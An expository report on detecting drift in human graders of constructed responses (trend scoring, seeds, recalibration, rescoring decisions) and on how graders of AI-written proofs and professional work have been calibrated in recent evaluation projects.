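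In one of ETS's examples, staff calculated weighted kappa for the whole panel every month. Over the previous two years it had ranged from 0.78 to 0.85 on the seeds and from 0.73 to 0.83 on double-scored responses. Staff investigated any month outside those ranges, and would also have investigated several months of movement in one direction. The routine is sensible, but kappa is poor at detecting severity. The grader in the earlier example who scored every essay a point too low still had a kappa of 0.80, which would be within the normal range for the seeds. Staff should also chart the panel's mean signed deviation.

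### Rescoring old responses

A programme that reuses a question must also check whether this year's graders apply the same standard as last year's. If average scores rise, students may have improved or the graders may have become more lenient. To find out which, staff mix responses from the earlier year into the current work, and the graders score them without knowing which are old. This is called trend scoring.

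In an ETS example, staff compared the old and new scores of 2,000 responses from the previous three years, including at least 25 at every score from 1 to 5. They made the comparison separately for each original score. If responses that had originally earned a 2 now averaged more than 2.25 or less than 1.75, staff flagged the question for drift.

The choice of old responses can make it look as if the standard has changed when it hasn't. If 250 of 2,000 students deserve the point on a one-point question, and graders in both years are right 90% of the time, the first year's graders will give a 1 to 225 of the 250 good answers and, by mistake, to 175 of the 1,750 bad ones. Nearly half of the 400 answers that got a 1 don't deserve it. When equally good graders rescore those 400 a year later, they will give a 1 to only about 55%. They will also give a 1 to about 11% of the answers that originally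 got a 0, some of which deserved a 1.

The table shows the average results if staff select 200 of the old answers in different ways.

| Answers selected, by original score | Original average | New average | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 zeros and 40 ones, as in the original year | 0.20 | 0.20 | None |
| 130 zeros and 70 ones | 0.35 | 0.27 | More severe |
| 100 zeros and 100 ones | 0.50 | 0.33 | More severe |
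| 190 zeros and 10 ones | 0.05 | 0.13 | More lenient |

The graders' standard is the same in every row, but with equal numbers of zeros and ones, an ordinary significance test would probably show strong evidence of drift. Rescoring more answers would make the evidence look even stronger, because the false difference would stay the same size while the margin of error shrank.

*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) examined how the choice of responses affects these comparisons. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) tested a solution on simulated scores, using samples of 50 to 1,000 responses. When nothing had changed, the usual test raised far too many false alarms if the sample had equal numbers of responses at each score. It worked properly only when the sample matched the original year's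 mix of scores. A mixture of the two designs gave results in between.

Matching the original mix would avoid the problem, but a rare score might appear only two or three times in the sample. NAEP therefore uses a mixed design, partly so that staff have enough examples to see what graders get wrong at the rarer scores.

Donoghue and Eckerly proposed a solution in 2024. Staff take the old responses that originally earned a particular score and look at the scores this year's graders give them. They compare these with the scores that second graders gave, in the original year, to responses with the same first score. In the example, second graders in the first year would also have given a 1 to about 55% of the answers that the first grader scored 1. If this year's graders do the same, there is no sign of drift, but a fall to 40% would suggest that they have become more severe. Staff repeat the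 comparison at each score and combine the results.

In the simulations, this method raised a false alarm about 1% to 2% of the time, however the researchers chose the responses. The best version gave more weight to the scores that were most common in the original year, and detected real changes 79% of the time on average. The simulated scores were more evenly distributed than many real ones, so the method may do slightly worse in practice.

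Trend scoring also shows a weakness in ETS's quarter-point rule. Responses that originally earned a 5 on a five-point scale can only stay the same or go down, so their average will fall even if the standard hasn't changed. For comparison, staff need records of how far the average fell when graders in the original year gave second scores. A programme that never reuses its questions can't do trend scoring. ETS suggests comparing its essay scores with other evidence, such as results on the multiple-choice section.

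### How much drift researchers have found

Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, studied markers of England's 2008 English writing test for 14-year-olds. They found no significant drift in severity across the group, but individual markers' severity was unstable over time. Markers also showed central tendency. Novices, experienced markers and team leaders changed in similar ways. Unstable severity is a problem for any board that adjusts marks by a fixed amount for each marker, as McManus and colleagues proposed for clinical examiners, because the correct adjustment may change from week to week.

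A University of Bristol report on the 2008 test, *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), shows that drift can be an improvement. On the shorter of two writing tasks, new markers were on average 0.9 marks too severe at the first check, and experienced markers 0.4. By the fifth check, new markers had become half a mark more lenient and experienced markers a quarter of a mark, which brought both groups closer to the correct marks. Graders in Hoskens and Wilson's feedback experiment, *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (2001), also drifted towards the average. A supervisor who sees movement on a chart should therefore check whether it is towards or away from the consensus before telling anyone to return to their first-day grading.

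The English markers knew that supervisors were monitoring them and that they could lose the work if they did badly, so they may have taken more care over the checks than over ordinary scripts. The 2017 American programme provides better evidence, because its seeds looked like live work. Its graders' average error hardly changed over the days they spent scoring, though individuals varied considerably from day to day. But the analysis measured the size of each error and not its direction, so a panel that went from slightly severe to slightly lenient would have looked stable. Graders on the evening shift made about one extra one-point error per 80 responses compared with those on the day shift. Fatigue may be the reason, but different people worked the two shifts.

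*Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, 2019) examined drift across three rounds of testing in a multi-state US programme. Grading in mathematics was fairly stable. Graders marked short answers in English slightly more severely each round. They scored separate qualities of each essay, and some of these became slightly harder to score well on while others became moderately easier.

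The effect on students' final results was tiny. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) puts the cumulative change from 2016 to 2018 at less than one point on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points, which is under a quarter of 1% of the range. The researchers worked for the company, which grades tests commercially, but their method was reasonable because they compared graders' scores on seeds with experts' scores.

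The total is small partly because some changes cancelled out. A school that uses the separate essay scores to judge, for example, its teaching of organisation could still mistake more lenient grading for better writing. The estimate is also an average across the programme, so it is a poor guide to the effect on a student whose grader had drifted. If that grader was half a point too severe and nobody else read the essay, the student would lose half a point on average, even in a year when the panel's average severity was exactly right.

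## Recalibrating graders and repairing scores

When a grader drifts from the standard, a supervisor has to recalibrate the grader and decide what to do about the scores already given. Programmes have several ways of recalibrating graders, but researchers have had trouble showing that these methods work.

### Tests, group sessions and private feedback

Many programmes regularly give all graders a short test, whether or not the programme has seen any drift. ETS requires GRE graders to pass one at the start of every session. Michelle Hanson, who has graded AP Seminar, told Best of SNO that its graders have to pass one every day. In Massachusetts, from their second day on a question, graders start each morning by scoring five responses that already have set scores. Under the state's 2017 rules, given in MCAS (2018), anyone who matches at least four of the set scores can begin work. The others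 compare the five responses with the rubric and anchors, and senior staff decide when they can start.

Five responses are too few to measure accuracy. A grader who is right 90% of the time will fail this test about one morning in 12, and one who is right 70% of the time will pass it about half the time. The test works better as a reminder of the standard and a reason to talk to graders who may be having trouble.

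NAEP has recalibrated whole teams together. NAEP's *Calibration of Scoring Raters* (2007) describes a pool of 300 already scored responses for each new question. The supervisor chose correctly scored responses that illustrated the standard well and grouped them into sets of five to ten. Everyone on the team scored the same set, and the supervisor got an agreement report for that set alone. Teams generally did this at the start of a shift and after any break longer than 15 minutes.

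Graders can't rely on scores they remember from training when the responses are fresh from live work. But the supervisor alone decides which scores in the pool are correct. If the supervisor and the team have both become lenient, graders will learn the lenient standard from the set. Massachusetts has a similar weakness, because it accepts a recently scored response if two people gave it the same score and a senior staff member approves it. Including a few responses from the original range-finding meeting would help, since their scores were set before any drift.

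Group sessions are also useful when several graders make the same mistake. NAEP's *Backreading* (2008) advises supervisors to stop scoring in that case and review examples of student work with everyone. AP Psychology has used pairs instead. Feldman, the table leader, told The Glen Echo that mental fatigue makes some graders less accurate by the third or fourth day, so everyone at the table grades a sample essay with a partner.

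If only one grader has a problem, a supervisor can deal with it privately. For *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback* (2019), Wendler, Leusner and colleagues surveyed 36 experienced ETS graders by telephone. The graders wanted immediate, concise feedback that explained why a score was wrong, and the less experienced ones wanted it more often. For example, "You gave these three essays a 3 because they have no conclusion, but the rubric doesn't require one" explains the error, while "You've been half a point low since Tuesday" only reports it. As with examiners' meetings, though, feedback that graders find useful may not make them more accurate.

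### Whether recalibration works

Graders seem to lose some accuracy when they stop for a while. In *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) found that accuracy in live GRE scoring fell as the number of days since a grader's last session rose. Graders who take long breaks may differ from those who don't, so the break may not explain the whole decline. In the GRE experiment by Wendler and colleagues, the effect of a first-day test lasted through at least three days of scoring. Together these results suggest that a test matters more after several days away than on every working morning, and neither study supports recalibrating after a short break such as lunch.

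In the best-known attempt to correct drift during a run, Hoskens and Wilson estimated each grader's severity in five successive periods of scoring an essay from California's Golden State Examination. They gave the results to table leaders while scoring continued, and the leaders interpreted them and passed the information on to their graders. Over the five periods, graders drifted towards the average.

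Hoskens and Wilson had planned to compare this feedback with a control condition, but the comparison failed, probably because table leaders who had learned from the reports what graders tend to get wrong used that knowledge with everyone. Without the comparison, it's hard to tell whether the feedback caused the drift towards the average. Graders might have converged anyway as they got used to the essays. Some of the movement may also be regression to the mean, since the grader who looks most severe in one period probably does so partly by chance and will tend to look less severe in the next.

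A later British experiment compared different amounts and kinds of feedback. In *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (2009), Sykes, Novaković and colleagues had 33 experienced examiners mark 100 answers to a GCSE English question, 20 a day for five days. Two groups received feedback only after the second day, and two received it after the second, third and fourth days. In each pair of groups, examiners in one group saw how far their marks were from the correct ones, while those in the other saw only where they had departed from their own usual level.

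Examiners who received three rounds of feedback were no more accurate than those who received one, and neither kind of feedback worked better than the other. The groups had only seven to nine members, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Every group received some feedback, so the experiment didn't test whether one round was better than none.

There is better evidence that a test before each shift protects students by keeping inaccurate graders out. In *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, Choi and Wolfe (2020) followed new essay graders as they gained experience. An extra training session with a mentor raised their accuracy on calibration tests by about 6%, but had a smaller effect on their accuracy on the essays that supervisors used to monitor live scoring. A possible explanation from Choi and Wolfe is that graders who fail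 a calibration test don't go on to live scoring, so the monitoring results leave out many of their least accurate days and training has less left to improve.

### How feedback can make grading worse

For a long time, English examination boards deliberately avoided giving examiners feedback partway through marking. According to Sykes and colleagues, examiners who marked on paper got one or two rounds of feedback at the start, and after that the boards checked their marking without telling them the results. The boards reasoned that a severe examiner who was told of their severity might become lenient, which would make any fixed adjustment to that examiner's marks inaccurate. McManus and colleagues also argued this.

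Graders can overcorrect even when they respond sensibly to feedback. Suppose a grader is neither severe nor lenient on average, and a supervisor reports the grader's average deviation on five responses every morning. If the grader's deviations have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, that average will typically be about 0.27 points from zero by chance. A grader who believes the figure and compensates in full will then grade about 0.27 points too high or too low that day. Supervisors can avoid this by waiting for more evidence, and by discussing particular responses rather than telling graders to score higher or lower.

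Graders may also learn to match one another instead of the standard. In a paired exercise like the one in AP Psychology, the less confident partner may defer to the other. If a programme judges graders by their agreement with a second grader, they can protect themselves by giving a 5 to an essay they think deserves a 6, because most colleagues will be within a point of it. Partners should write down their scores separately before they talk, and then compare both with a consensus score.

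A group session can also cause the whole panel to drift. If someone asks whether a vague example counts and the leader says "I'd give it to them", thirty graders may start giving credit for vague examples.

### After a failed check

A supervisor has to make separate decisions about the grader and the scores. Coaching or pausing a grader protects the students whose work comes next, but it does nothing for those whose work the grader has just scored. A reasonable set of decisions would be:

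| What the supervisor finds | What happens to the grader | What happens to the scores since the last good check |
|---|---|---|
| Most graders missed the same responses | Carries on | Leave them alone and review the consensus scores |
| A few near misses, with nothing wrong in recent live work | Carries on, with more back-reading | Leave them alone |
| A misunderstanding of one rule | Gets coaching and takes a new check | Rescore the responses that depend on the rule |
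| Steady severity or leniency | Pauses until they pass a new check | Rescore them all |
| Erratic scoring, or another failure after retraining | Leaves the question | Rescore them all and sample earlier work |

Testing companies' rules are usually simpler. DRC's *Handscoring Requirements Process* requires the company to retrain or remove an inaccurate grader, discard that grader's scores and give the responses to someone else. In Massachusetts, the main check on most high-school and science questions combines the morning test with at least ten back-readings. A grader has to match 70% of the scores exactly and come within one point on 90%. If the grader is still below that level at the end of the day, MCAS instructs staff to void all the grader's scores from that shift, and other graders rescore the responses on later days. A grader can retrain twice on a question and has to leave it after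 a third failure.

Pearson, which graded other Massachusetts questions, relied on seeded responses. A grader with poor results after at least ten seeds got a warning. If the grader hadn't improved after five more, the software locked them out and gave them a ten-response test. Graders who passed could continue, but any who fell below the standard at a later check had to leave, and Pearson reset all their scores.

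A fixed limit on failures can be unfair on a long job. With five test responses and ten back-readings, a grader has to match 11 of 15 scores to reach 70%. A grader who is right 80% of the time will fall short by chance on 16% of days and reach a third failure after about 18 shifts on average. More back-reading on bad days reduces this risk, but a supervisor should still look at how often a grader has failed as well as the total number of failures.

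Sometimes the grader who made the errors also corrects them. In the English on-screen system that Sykes and colleagues describe, every 20th script was a seed. If an examiner gave a seed an unacceptable mark, the team leader could review the previous 20 scripts and ask the examiner to re-mark them. Having the same examiner re-mark is quick, but it makes sense only if the examiner now understands the mistake. It is safer to use a different grader who can't see the first scores.

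Erratic grading leaves a programme little choice but to rescore everything. Cassidy's *'Erratic' marking deterred students* describes a GCSE religious studies examiner whose marking had "no rhyme nor reason", although the examiner had marked satisfactorily in previous years. The examination board Edexcel found out after schools complained. It had all candidates' papers from nine schools re-marked, and 340 candidates received better results.

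### Sixty essays between two checks

Suppose a grader passes a check in the morning, scores 60 essays and then fails a ten-response check, with four scores correct and six a point too low. The supervisor pauses the grader, confirms that colleagues scored the same ten responses correctly, and then has to decide what to do about the 60 essays already scored.

The supervisor doesn't know it, but the grader scored the first 24 essays accurately and then scored 22 of the remaining 36 one point too low. The table compares four decisions. The comparison assumes that a second grader is right 80% of the time and otherwise one point too high or too low equally often, and that the supervisor is right 90% of the time.

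| Decision | Essays left with a wrong score |
|---|---|
| Leave the scores alone | 22, all too low |
| Add a point to all 60 | 38, all too high |
| Have a second grader replace all 60 scores | About 12, some too high and some too low |
| Have a second grader score all 60, with the supervisor settling any differences | About 5 |

Adding a point is worse than doing nothing, because it makes correct scores wrong. The Center for Assessment describes a similar adjustment for drift between two groups of graders, based on the average difference when one group rescores a sample of the other's work. This adjustment can make the groups' averages comparable, but it can't identify which essays have the wrong score.

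The last option takes 60 readings by the second grader and about 27 by the supervisor. Looking for the point where the drift began wouldn't save much of that work. If the supervisor rescored 12 essays from the middle of the batch, with errors about as large as the grader's, the average gap between their scores would have a margin of error of about half a point. With 600 essays instead of 60, larger samples would be worth the extra work.

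Scores from before the morning check may also be wrong, because inaccurate graders sometimes pass short tests by luck. A sensible precaution is to have someone rescore 20 or 30 essays from the day before. If the original scores were also too low on average, the rescoring should go back to the previous check.

### Changing the rubric during the run

Changing the rubric during grading can be unfair to students even if every grader applies it accurately. In the earlier example about free buses, a student earns a 2 for saying that something else could have reduced traffic and a 3 for explaining how. Suppose many students write "maybe petrol got more expensive", and graders give them a 2. On the third day, the panel decides that the connection is obvious and the answer deserves a 3. Either rule would be fair if it applied to everybody, but two students who wrote the same sentence would now get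 different scores because one answer was graded on Monday and the other on Thursday.

The panel therefore has to revisit the earlier 2s, the only scores that can change under the new rule. Some will become 3s, and a few responses that also describe useful evidence will become 4s. If graders have already scored 9,000 responses and given 30% of them a 2, someone has to reread 2,700. The panel also has to correct any anchors, test responses and seeds that it scored under the old rule.

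A clarification needs a similar check. If the rubric was unclear about petrol, some graders may have been giving a 3 all along, so the panel should sample both the 2s and the 3s. If there is no time to reread, it's fairer to keep the old rule until the end of the run and improve it for the next one, unless it's factually wrong. Olympiad coordinators accept much the same restriction when they keep to the scheme the jury approved.

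Staff can repair scores only if they can find the affected responses, so they need to know who gave each score, when, and under which version of the rubric. For each ruling, they should record the time, the reason and an example response. NAEP staff share changes to the scoring documents as they make them. After each survey, they also update their records of decisions from training and scoring, which later trainers need when they compare scores across years.

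Staff should also record the responses used in each check, the grader's scores and the action that followed. The daily report in MCAS has a column for the action beside each grader's results. When staff replace a score, they should keep the old one so they can see how much the rescoring changed. If they later discover that a wrong consensus score caused the failed check, they can also review the replacements against the originals.

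## How graders of AI-written work have been calibrated so far

AI developers and university researchers have recruited experts to grade thousands of AI-written proofs, essays and business documents. They have generally adopted only part of examination boards' procedure. Most ran a pilot or practice round and had two people grade some of the responses, but they rarely report using anchors, qualifying sets or seeded responses.

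### A pilot for 5,062 proofs

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 proofs by six AI models for 1,010 problems, mostly from school olympiads. Thirteen graders, who had all competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it, divided the proofs into correct and incorrect and gave a short reason for each judgment. The work took four weeks.

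Four experienced graders began with a pilot of about 300 proofs, about 35% of which went to two graders. The organisers watched the graders closely, encouraged them to ask about any small ambiguity, and then rewrote the instructions. Under the final rules, a proof is correct if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points in a full grading. A proof loses one point for a computational slip that is easy to fix, so it can still pass with one such slip. It fails if a step labelled trivial isn't obvious, or if it relies on a theorem that can't be found with a quick online search.

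Across the project, about 10% of the proofs had two graders. When the two disagreed, a coordinator checked whether a grader had misunderstood the instructions or missed an error, or whether the instructions were ambiguous. Graders could also abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain, and fewer than 3% of the proofs are marked uncertain.

Most of the disagreements came from overlooked errors, which clearer instructions couldn't have prevented. A rule can settle a dispute like the two historians' over a wrong date, but it can't help a grader who hasn't noticed the mistake, and an anchor response probably wouldn't help much either. More time or a second reader might help. Mixing in proofs with known flaws would at least show which graders miss them.

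### From 90.4% agreement to a 5% error rate

When two people graded the same proof, they gave the same verdict 90.4% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. Dekoninck and colleagues used this figure to estimate how often a single grader is wrong. Suppose every grader has the same probability $p$ of giving the wrong verdict, and that two graders' errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

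$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

This rearranges to $p^2 - p + 0.048 = 0$, which gives $p \approx 0.05$. The margin of error on the agreement figure puts $p$ between 3.6% and 6.5%. The equation has a second solution, 95%, because two people who are nearly always wrong about a yes-or-no question agree just as often as two who are nearly always right. The agreement figure alone can't rule this out, but such a high error rate is implausible for former olympiad contestants.

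Independence is a more doubtful assumption, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose 192 proofs in every 1,000 contain a flaw that half of all graders would miss, and graders never make a mistake on the other 808. Two graders will disagree on 96 proofs, which matches the observed rate of 9.6%. But each grader is wrong on 96 proofs, so the error rate is 9.6%, nearly double the published estimate. Both graders miss the flaw in 48 proofs, which counts as agreement.

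If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two graders' errors, the general relationship is

$$1 - 0.904 = 2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

The error rate is the original 5% when $\rho = 0$, 7.4% when $\rho = 0.3$, and 10.8% when $\rho = 0.5$. A negative correlation is hard to imagine here, so 5% is best read as a minimum.

Graders may also err mostly in one direction. Suppose they sometimes overlook a flaw but never reject a valid proof. Of every 100 proofs in the corpus, about 43 are labelled correct, so a grader fails 57, all of them flawed. The other grader would have passed 4.8 of those 57 on average, or 8.4%. If graders miss 8.4% of all flawed proofs, the overall error rate is still about 5%, but every error is a flawed proof labelled correct. About one in eight of the proofs labelled correct would then be wrong, which matters to anyone who trains a model on them.

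After several hundred proofs, the organisers began showing graders a summary of each proof and a list of possible problems, written by OpenAI's o4-mini without a verdict. Graders reported that this made them faster and better at finding errors. It may also have made their errors more alike, because two people who rely on the same list can both miss what it leaves out. Dekoninck and colleagues checked for bias by comparing how often graders agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This is reasonable evidence that graders weren't simply adopting the model's opinion, but it's a weak test of whether pairs of graders had begun to overlook the same flaws. To test that, the organisers could have shown the list to only one grader in some pairs.

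### An AI judgement beside the proof

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, used the full olympiad scale from 0 to 7. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 435 proofs that three AI models wrote for 145 competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions. Two experts had rated trial schemes from 0 to 3, and in the last round both gave 35 of the 36 schemes at least a 2. But they complained that many schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma, and that partial credit tended to follow the official solution. Graders were told to use the schemes as a reference rather than a checklist.

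To calibrate the grading, two experts independently scored 108 proofs, three for each of 36 problems. They discussed their disagreements, refined the rules and passed on what they had learned to the rest of the five-person team. In the full dataset, 41% of the proofs had two graders, whose scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. When the gap was larger, the two graders had to agree on whether the proof was wrong (0), partly done (1–3), nearly complete (4–6) or fully correct (7).

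The 87.5% rate of agreement within one point depends partly on how many proofs were easy to grade. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that only 122 of the 435 expert scores were between 2 and 5. If the double-graded proofs had the same mix, and all the larger disagreements were over proofs in that range, then graders were more than a point apart on nearly half of those proofs. That is the worst case, but it shows that the overall rate reveals little about agreement on partial credit. The double-graded proofs were also not a random sample, since they came from all the 2025 contests and every year of two regional olympiads.

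In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave graders less help with these middling proofs. The main guideline for their similarly named IMO-ProofBench describes only four scores: 7 for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for some relevant results and 0 for nothing useful. Graders could give any whole number, so they had to decide for themselves when a proof deserved a 2, 3, 4 or 5. When they released 1,000 of these gradings as a test for AI graders, the researchers merged the scores into four categories to reduce noise.

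ProofBench's graders could also consult an AI judgement before scoring. Suppose one grader would have given a proof 2 points and the other 4, and the AI judgement is 6. If each moves halfway towards it, they give 4 and 5. These scores count as agreeing because they are within one point, so nobody discusses the proof, even though both graders have moved away from their own views. The graders also worked together in meeting rooms, which makes it even harder to tell how independent their scores were.

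This matters more than usual because Ma and colleagues use the human scores to evaluate AI graders. If an AI judgement influenced the humans, AI graders will seem to match human opinion better than they do. The effect may have been small, since consulting the judgement was optional and graders also had reference solutions. An AI judgement might also help graders notice flaws they had missed, and missed flaws were the main problem in the Open Proof Corpus. Graders could get that benefit without biasing the agreement figure if they recorded a score before reading the judgement and any change afterwards.

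### Scoring before seeing the AI's grade

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), an AI model graded other models' answers to business-school case questions, and three people with training in case grading checked a sample of its work. Each did one practice assignment. On live assignments, they read the case and the instructor's solution, wrote their own rubric and scored the answer before they saw the AI grader's rubric and score.

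The three graders' independent scores were often far apart. They all graded the same ten answers, and only 14 of the 30 pairs of scores (46.7%) were within ten percentage points. One answer received scores from 0% to 100%. The graders had never agreed on what a good answer should contain, because each used a personal rubric. The result is therefore better evidence of how experts grade without a common standard than of how calibration works, and the estimate is rough because it rests on only ten answers.

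The same check also shows why graders should commit to a score first. Only 40% of the human scores were within ten points of the AI grader's, yet after reading its score and reasons, the graders called its grading acceptable or mainly acceptable 96% of the time. If Patel and colleagues had asked only for approval, as back-reading does, the AI grader would have looked almost perfect.

### Comparing whole pieces of professional work

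*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work. Graders from the relevant occupation read a request, such as one for a financial forecast, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work instead of giving them numerical scores. At least one piece was by a human professional. The graders still needed similar views on what makes one document better than another, though they didn't have to agree on what a score of 4 means.

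Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three people graded every attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. With that much grading to do, a project would understandably hesitate to use graders' time on seeded responses.

OpenAI required the experts who created its tasks to have at least four years' experience in their occupation and to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. It then found additional experts for the grading. Patwardhan and colleagues don't make clear whether these additional experts took the same quiz, and they don't give its content or pass mark, so readers can't tell whether it was a qualifying set or only a test of the project's rules.

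Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, by an unusual measure. Let $H$ be 1 if a grader prefers the AI's work, 0 if they prefer the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is the average of

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

A tie against a win therefore counts as half an agreement. Graders who chose at random would reach 50% agreement if they never called a tie, and 56% if they used all three verdicts equally often. If there were no ties and every comparison had a right answer, the formula from the Open Proof Corpus would put each grader's error rate at about 18%. But many of these disagreements may not be errors, because graders also considered style, format and relevance, on which good professionals differ. Averaging many verdicts gives a fairly stable win rate for a model, but one grader's verdict on one document is not very reliable.

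### Graders who can follow the mathematics

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) put most of their effort in *QEDBench* into choosing graders. Five AI models tried to solve the benchmark's 272 late undergraduate or early graduate mathematics problems. The researchers recruited 48 people with at least some doctoral coursework to grade the results, and gave them only problems in the fields in which they published. The graders spent more than 1,000 hours in total.

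Graders scored each proof as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, using a version of the rubric adapted to the problem. A proof needed at least 0.9 to pass. One that left out a small edge case got 0.9 and passed, while one with a calculation mistake got 0.75 and failed, even if the mistake didn't affect the rest of the proof. Graders had to give full credit to any complete proof, including one that took a different route from the reference solution. Two people graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

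The main paper doesn't describe any training or report how often the first two graders disagreed. Without that figure, it's difficult to judge the AI graders that Gonzalez and colleagues compare with the humans. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated at 0.69 with the human scores. That would be disappointing if two humans' scores typically correlate at 0.9, but about as good as can be expected if they correlate at 0.7.

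*IMProofBench* (2025) reports how closely human graders agreed on answers to research-level problems. Several people graded the answers to 18 questions, which gave 144 pairs of judgements. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave the same score 56.2% of the time and were within one point 89.6% of the time. The second figure is high partly because the scale has only four points, so even random scores would be within one point 62.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.40.

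Graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the reasoning contained incorrect logic. The researchers expect their regular graders to do better, because they know their own questions more thoroughly than the participants in this check did. That is plausible but hard to test, because the more specialised a proof is, the fewer people can tell whether its grader was right.

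### Physicians and essay graders

Ten physicians graded AI answers to fill-in-the-blank medical questions for *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026). All ten graded the answers to the same 200 questions. Two physicians graded the answers to each remaining question, and a third added a rating when they disagreed. The 200 shared questions make it easy to identify strict and lenient graders.

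*ClinConsensus* (2026) used 135 physicians, more than half of them residents, in two separately organised groups. A chief physician checked quality and recorded 1,857 actions, the closest any of these projects came to back-reading. The reliability analysis compares the two groups, not individual physicians. Two groups can produce nearly identical averages even if each contains some very strict and some very lenient graders, so the comparison is better evidence about a ranking of models than about the score of any one answer.

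*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) makes the clearest use of anchors, although its graders scored essays by participants in an experiment on learning with AI, not essays written entirely by AI. The graders were recruited online, and all had a master's degree or doctorate. They passed a comprehension check and read two example essays with suggested scores and detailed reasons. Each then scored five essays on several scales from 0 to 10. With only two examples, they had no illustration of most scores on each scale.

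The researchers also told graders that they were more likely to win a $10 bonus if their scores were close to those of others grading the same essays. This rewards agreement instead of accuracy, and encourages graders to score unusual essays as they expect others to. A bonus for matching consensus scores on a few seeded essays would have cost no more, though someone would have had to set those scores first.

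### Which steps each project used

In the table, "not reported" means a project's main account of its grading doesn't mention the step, though the project may have taken it. "Not done" means the account shows that the project didn't take the step.

| Step | Dekoninck and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Gonzalez and colleagues | Patwardhan and colleagues | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
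| Pilot, practice or training | Pilot, about 300 proofs | Pilot, 108 proofs | Early study with a simpler scale; training not reported | Training for experts; unclear for added graders | One practice assignment |
| Common rubric | Pass rule with examples | Scheme for each problem | Six levels, adapted to each problem | Not reported | Not done |
| Anchor responses | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
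| Qualifying test | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Quiz for experts; unclear for added graders | Not reported |
| More than one grader | About 10% of proofs | 41% of proofs | Where possible | Three per attempt | Three on ten answers |
| AI opinion hidden until graders scored | Not done for most proofs | Not done | Not reported | Not reported | Done |
| Seeded responses | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
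| Agreement between graders | 90.4%, same verdict | 87.5%, within one point of seven | Not reported | 71%, with half credit for a tie against a win | 46.7%, within ten percentage points |

Each percentage in the last row measures something different, so they can't be used to rank the projects. They may also change as AI models improve, even if the graders don't. In GDPval, graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win. Agreement should fall as models' work gets closer in quality to professionals' work.

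For proofs, agreement could rise instead, even if graders miss many of the flaws. Suppose 950 of 1,000 proofs are valid and graders recognise all of those, but each grader independently misses half of the 50 flawed ones. On average, two graders would disagree on only 25 proofs and agree on 97.5%, well above the figure for the Open Proof Corpus.

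## Whether anchors drawn from human work prepare graders for AI output

Graders learn from anchors what the rubric requires of a 5 and what a 5 usually looks like. They use both when grading, which does no harm as long as live responses succeed and fail in the same ways as the anchors. In an experiment by Popp and colleagues, using different anchors changed the rank order of children's writing, which suggests that graders learn a good deal from anchors that isn't in the rubric. What they learn may not apply to AI output, because an AI model can write fluent, well-organised text even when its reasoning is unsound.

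### Two proofs of the same theorem

Suppose a contest asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes of the form $4k+1$, such as 5, 13 and 17. One invented answer reads:

> say theres only finitely many, $p_1$ to $p_n$. take $N = (2p_1p_2\cdots p_n)^2+1$. its odd so every prime that divides it is $4k+1$ (known for a square plus 1). but none of the $p$'s divide it. contradiction

Another reads:

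> Suppose there are only finitely many primes of the form $4k+1$, namely $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$. Let $N = 4p_1p_2\cdots p_n + 1$. Since $N$ is of the form $4k+1$, it must have a prime factor of this form. But dividing $N$ by any $p_i$ leaves a remainder of 1, so this prime factor is not in our list. This contradicts the assumption that the list was complete. Hence there are infinitely many primes of the form $4k+1$.

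The untidy proof is correct and relies on a standard theorem that contestants can normally cite. The tidy proof is wrong because a number of the form $4k+1$ can be a product of primes that are not of that form. For example, if the list contained only 5, $N$ would be 21, which is 3 × 7. No small correction would fix the argument, so a coordinator using the olympiad scale might give the untidy proof 7 points and the tidy one 0 or 1.

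A hurried grader could easily score them the other way round. The second proof defines its terms, proceeds in order and reaches the right conclusion. It also closely resembles a famous correct proof about primes of the form $4k+3$, in which the corresponding step is valid. Students who write this neatly have usually understood the problem, so a grader trained on students' scripts has some reason to trust the presentation.

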